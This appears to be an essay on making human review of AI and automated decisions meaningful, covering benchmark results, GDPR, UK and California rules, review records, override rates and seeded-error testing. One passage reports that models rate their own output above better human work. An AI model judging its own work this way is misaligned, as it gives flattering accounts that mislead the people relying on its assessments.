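Models seem to be much worse at judging whether work is good than at finding a specific mistake in it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they were strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. Random guessing would reach 60% on a test of that size about one time in 25.

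A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted, perhaps rightly, that the judges had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Agreement with experts also doesn't prove a judgement correct, since the proposals they rejected might have worked. But an employer who wants AI to decide which reports a person should read is asking for the same kind of quick judgement.

Another problem is that models can prefer their own output to better human work. The research group Epoch AI found this when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. A firm that asks a model to judge a report the model wrote can expect a favourable answer. Using a different model should help, although models tend to share blind spots. It is also better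 to ask for errors than for a grade, because the reviewer can look up an alleged error but not whether a report deserves 8 out of 10.

### Whether persuasive text needs a higher standard

A well-argued document no longer shows that its author understands the subject. The Law Gazette describes a claimant who said her employer had dismissed her for raising concerns about mouldy cheese. She had apparently used ChatGPT for her statement and submissions, which were wordy but relevant. But her spoken arguments were vague, and the judge suspected that she didn't understand her own claim.

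Research proposals show a similar gap. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in the experts' estimates of their chance of success. A reviewer who judges them by presentation will rate them too highly.

A simple rule is to assume that all AI output is well written and to give no credit for it. The amount of checking would then depend on how long the output is and how much harm an error could do, both of which a reviewer can estimate before reading. Reviewers would spend more time checking sources and less time reading to see whether the text sounds right. Requiring more checking for persuasive text also seems reasonable, but that rule would be harder to apply, because reviewers would have to read the text to judge how persuasive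 it was, and the most effective persuasion is the kind that readers don't notice.

One objection to checking sources is that it takes too long. If the skeleton makes one checkable claim per 100 words, it makes 1,320 claims. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 220 hours, while reading the skeleton would take nine. Reading for plausibility also works sometimes, and it was how Chris Rudge came to suspect Deloitte's report.

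The reviewer doesn't need to check all 1,320 claims. If the decision depends on 20 of them, checking those takes three hours and 20 minutes, less than half the time it takes to read the whole skeleton, and is far more likely to expose an invented case. Identifying the 20 takes some skill, but the submitter can be required to propose them and the opponent can add to the list. Experts should still read the parts where their knowledge might help, as Rudge's did. They should open the source if something seems odd, but they shouldn't count a claim as checked just because nothing about it seemed odd.

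Standards also need to rise with length, because at the same error rate and catch rate a longer output leaves more surviving errors. An employer could adopt a scale like this:

| Length of everything submitted for one decision | What the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 20 pages | A source check of every claim the decision depends on |
| 20 to 100 pages | The same, plus a statement of claims with exact sources |
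| More than 100 pages | The same, plus a second reviewer with a separate job and an AI error list that a person confirms |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and a two-page prescription for a dangerous drug needs more careful review than a 200-page company history. A scale like this mainly gives people a reason to keep documents short. If important claims are still unchecked when time runs out, the reviewer should ask for a shorter version or more time rather than approve the document based only on the pages someone happened to read.

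## How to show that a person reviewed a decision

A reviewer who has checked the right claims may later have to prove it to a court, a regulator or the person the decision affects. This proof can matter a lot for decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a visa. Data protection law treats such a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and then gives the individual extra rights or forbids the decision.

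### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit or a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that EU regulators have required more than token human involvement since 2017, so decisions still fall under Article 22 if an employee rubber-stamps every score.

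In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit bureau can therefore fall under Article 22 even if one of the lender's employees signs the refusal.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for suspending drivers' accounts automatically over suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore doesn't show how much review would have been enough. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and as of October 8 there was no final court ruling.

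The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations there may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them comment, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation avoids these duties if there is *meaningful human involvement*, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what that means. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

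1. assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person it affects. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count.

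The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on May 29 and does not appear to have published a final version yet, so the details may change.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as a Colorado law described by Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. National Law Review's *The CCPA and Automated Decision-Making Technologies (ADMT)* (2025) gives California's three-part definition of human involvement. A person must:

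1. understand the technology's output well enough to base a decision on it;
2. analyse that output, together with other information that bears on the decision;
3. be free to make or change the decision in light of that analysis.

During the consultation, some people asked the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, to require explicitly that reviewers have enough time. The agency replied in its *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". It also told businesses that a reviewer does not have to examine "all" information.

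A separate California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal at work. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) reports that from July 1, 2027, a human reviewer must independently verify an automated decision using information from outside the system. This requirement is closer to a source check than anything in the other tests. The ICO's fifth criterion, for example, refers to the data behind the decision, and if that data is wrong, a reviewer who looks at nothing else will confirm the mistake.

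Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about how companies design high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it.

| Law | Applies from | What a person has to do | If nobody does it |
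| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | February 2026 | Meet the ICO's five criteria (draft) | The decision is usually lawful, but with safeguards |
| California privacy regulations | January 2027 | Understand and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision | The business must give notice, information and usually an opt-out |
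| California SB 947 | July 2027 | Verify the output with outside information | The employer may not rely on it to discipline or dismiss |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Oversee the system, with the means to override or stop it | The system or the way an organisation uses it breaks the Act |

None of these laws sets a minimum share of the tool's errors that a reviewer must catch. A well-trained official with full authority could consider every file, satisfy the ICO's criteria, and still miss most of the errors.

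### The manager who reads the "green" candidates

The ICO also looked at how employers use automated tools to screen job applicants. It spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that they took part voluntarily. Most thought their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO concluded that many were relying on solely automated decisions.

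The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* uses a case study to explain the problem. A tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the recruiting manager can see the rating and the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

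So a manager using the same tool on the same afternoon can make some decisions personally and leave others to the software. The manager is also checking the candidates rated green, where mistakes are easier to discover anyway. If the tool wrongly rates a weak candidate green, the manager will probably notice from the answers or at the interview. But when a strong candidate is turned away because of a red rating, the employer never discovers the mistake.

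In the ICO's contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, can also consult other material such as CVs, and then decides. This counts as meaningful human involvement, but it may take most of the time the tool was supposed to save. Reviewing 160 red candidates at six minutes each takes 16 hours. An employer who can't spare that time can instead acknowledge that the rejections are automated and apply the safeguards, which the ICO accepts.

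The thirty employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator are not a representative sample, but they are unlikely to be the most careless. Firms' own reports are more reassuring. In a government survey quoted in ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. However, the manager's employer could also have truthfully said that it checks outputs.

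### What the record should contain

In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. A note such as "reviewed, no issues" meets that request in form only, because nobody can check it. A useful record specifies which items the reviewer compared.

Suppose a council's tool recommends refusing someone housing support because their income is too high. The reviewer might record:

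| Claim in the recommendation | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income is £2,400 a month | Payslips, August to October | Wrong: £1,400 |
| Applicant lives alone | Application form, question 6 | Correct |
| No medical needs mentioned | Doctor's letter, page 2 | Omission: the letter describes a disability |

A stranger can repeat the review in a few minutes if the record gives the reviewer's name, the date, the version of the recommendation, the reason for the final decision and the document that each checked fact came from. If the officer in Kémy Adé's case had recorded which document the job duties came from, the department could have seen whether the officer skipped the check or compared the letter with somebody else's file.

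In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO asks for a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with reasons. This log is useful, but cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI also need a record, because they are usually the great majority and include every error the reviewer missed.

A reviewer can fill in such a table without opening any documents, or have a model fill it in. Software can make this harder by logging which documents the reviewer opened and when. It can also save the reviewer's own view before showing the tool's recommendation, and Ghanem proposes tracking how many decisions have such a record. Some courts require signed certificates that name a responsible person, but these don't usually include this evidence, whereas an audit file normally does.

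### Time per case

The best-known example of implausibly quick review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor could reject 300,000 claims in 100 hours, less than three weeks' work. Software had first picked out claims where the treatment did not match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses.

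Cigna replied that the software was a simple matching tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. Patients brought a class action, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims and let others go ahead. The ruling did not settle how the doctors had worked, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened.

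A very short time spent on a decision is good evidence that it was not reviewed. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because the file may have been open on the screen while the reviewer was away.

An average review time can also hide very short reviews. Suppose the recruiting manager spends six minutes on each of 40 green candidates and three seconds on each of 160 red ones. The average is 74 seconds, which sounds quick but perhaps defensible, although the median is only three seconds. An employer should therefore look at the median, and at separate figures for acceptances and rejections.

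It also helps to time a few careful reviews first. If a competent person needs eight minutes to compare a housing application with its documents, 120 applications would take 16 hours, so an official given that many in an eight-hour day has half the time needed. In its toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and this calculation shows whether they have.

### Override rates

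If a tool makes mistakes, people who review its recommendations properly should sometimes overrule it. Suppose a tool recommends approving or refusing 10,000 benefit claims and gets 4% of them, or 400, wrong. If the reviewers overrule 0.1% of the recommendations, they change ten. Even if all ten changes are right, the reviewers have corrected only 2.5% of the errors, and 390 people still get the wrong decision.

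In general, for a tool that recommends yes or no,

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

The true catch rate is lower if some of the overrides were mistakes.

The tool's error rate has to be measured separately from the reviewers' overrides. For example, a second team could decide 200 randomly chosen cases without seeing the tool's recommendations. If the tool is wrong in eight of them, the estimated error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The uncertainty hardly matters in this example, because the reviewers' catch rate would be below 6% anywhere in that range. The sampled cases also have to be comparable to the ones the reviewers see. If the tool passes only its most doubtful cases to a person, it will be wrong in more than 4% of those, and the person should override it more often.

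Ghanem writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This conclusion is fair over many cases but not over a few. With a 4% error rate, a batch of 50 cases has a 13% chance of containing no errors, so an official who changed nothing may have reviewed every case properly. For a batch of 200, that chance is about one in 3,500.

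Pushing reviewers to override more recommendations can make decisions worse. Suppose the council sets a target of 4%, to match the error rate, and busy officials meet it by reversing 400 recommendations at random. On average, 16 of those recommendations will have been wrong and 384 right. The override rate would then match the target, but the number of wrong decisions would rise from 400 to 768.

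The council can guard against this by having a second person decide a sample of the cases, both overrides and acceptances, without knowing what the first reviewer did. It should also log corrections that leave the outcome unchanged. If an officer removes invented job duties from a letter but still refuses the application for a sound reason, the officer has caught an error that an override rate would not count.

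### Seeded errors

An override rate gives only an upper limit on the catch rate. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches can measure the catch rate directly, at least for the kinds of error someone thinks to plant. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, using software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag.

A council could test its officials by adding 20 fictional applications to a month's work, each with a recommendation that contains a known mistake. If the officials catch 16 of the mistakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so it makes sense to pool several months of results before judging anyone. At eight minutes per application, the test takes less than three hours of reviewing time a month, plus the time needed to write the cases.

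The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the tool actually makes. A payslip for a negative amount is too easy to spot, and if the tool often leaves out medical letters, some of the fictional recommendations should leave them out too. Someone also has to keep a list of the fictional cases and remove them before the council pays anyone.

Seeding can affect how many errors reviewers catch. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer who finds a planted mistake every week may stay more alert than one who hasn't found anything for months. This helps while the seeding continues, but a council that tests its officials for one month and then stops shouldn't assume that they still catch as many errors.

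The ICO's toolkit lists overrides and caseloads among the ways to meet its expectations, but "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information only as an option for organisations to consider. This seems the wrong way round, since only a test with known errors, or an independent second decision, can show how many errors reviewers miss.

### Green: human review can make a bad tool acceptable

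Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to the tool when it is wrong, overrule it when it is right, and don't reliably notice bias. He argues that the policies also make things worse, because an agency can justify using a tool that would be unacceptable on its own by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

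Suppose a tool for detecting benefit fraud is wrong about 20% of the people it flags. Few councils would let it stop payments automatically. The supplier suggests that an official confirm each flag, and a council agrees. If the official catches a quarter of the errors, 15% of the people flagged still wrongly lose their benefits. On Green's account, the council bought the tool because of the promise of review.

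He would require the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that justification before the agency adopts the tool.

The UK rules create the kind of incentive he worries about. An organisation that can claim meaningful human involvement avoids the safeguards for automated decisions, so it gains by describing its software as "decision support", as the employers in the ICO's recruitment findings did. In California, people who commented on the draft regulations made the same objection, and said that businesses had used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The state agency answered that its definition sets a performance standard and that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". The agency is right about the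 wording of the rule, but the rule has no effect on a business that claims to be exempt until someone investigates.

One good reply to Green is that much of the evidence concerns people who had little besides the prediction to go on. An official with the payslips can do far better, because comparing two numbers is easy. An applicant may also have a circumstance that appears in none of the data, such as a flood that destroyed her records. Somebody has to be able to hear about it and act, which review allows and testing a tool in advance doesn't. Officials also make mistakes without AI, so the 15% in the example is damning only if the old system did better.

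These replies justify some human review, but they don't justify a rule that requires a person without any check on what that person achieves. All of them are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. If a council plants errors and finds that its official catches 80% of them, it has good evidence to offer him. Until a council has measured the catch rate, it should not count the official as a safeguard when deciding whether to buy the tool.

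Ghanem goes further for software security and predicts that, when there are very many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than having people approve every one. Nobody has tested this directly. It need not contradict the ICO's view of spot checks, because the two concern different aims. A careful audit of 200 refusals may be the better way to discover that a tool is faulty, but an applicant whose refusal is not among them still has no human decision. A council with enough staff can audit a sample and also review every case properly, but one without enough would do better to audit properly and admit that its decisions are automated than to have officials approve thousands of cases at a glance.

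### Elish: the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Elish draws attention to the role of automation in the crash, which many accounts blame on pilot error. The automation had left the pilots out of practice and then handed them control when the speed sensors failed.

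The official with 120 housing applications a day is in a similar position. Someone else chose the tool and set the caseload, but only the official's name is on the file when a disabled applicant wrongly loses her support.

Holding a reviewer responsible works when the reviewer controls the conditions, since somebody has to answer for a decision and people check more carefully if they expect to be held responsible. Floyd, the California lawyer fined over fictitious quotations, chose to use AI and when to use it, and he could have read the cases. He can't use Elish's argument as an excuse, because it is about people who are blamed for more than they could control.

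A law can require a person's involvement without making that person liable. The Dutch regulator fined Uber rather than an employee, and the duties in the GDPR fall on organisations. Ghanem suggests separating the person who approves individual actions from a named owner who sets the policy and answers for the results. He adds that an operator without the necessary competence, information or time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

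But an employer can still discipline the official, whatever the regulator does, and the records described above can help or hurt their case. A log showing only that the official opened the doctor's letter and approved the refusal anyway looks bad. If it also records the caseload, the time available and who set them, it shows that nobody could have read the letter properly in four minutes. An official in that position should write down which checks there was no time for and decline to sign for them.
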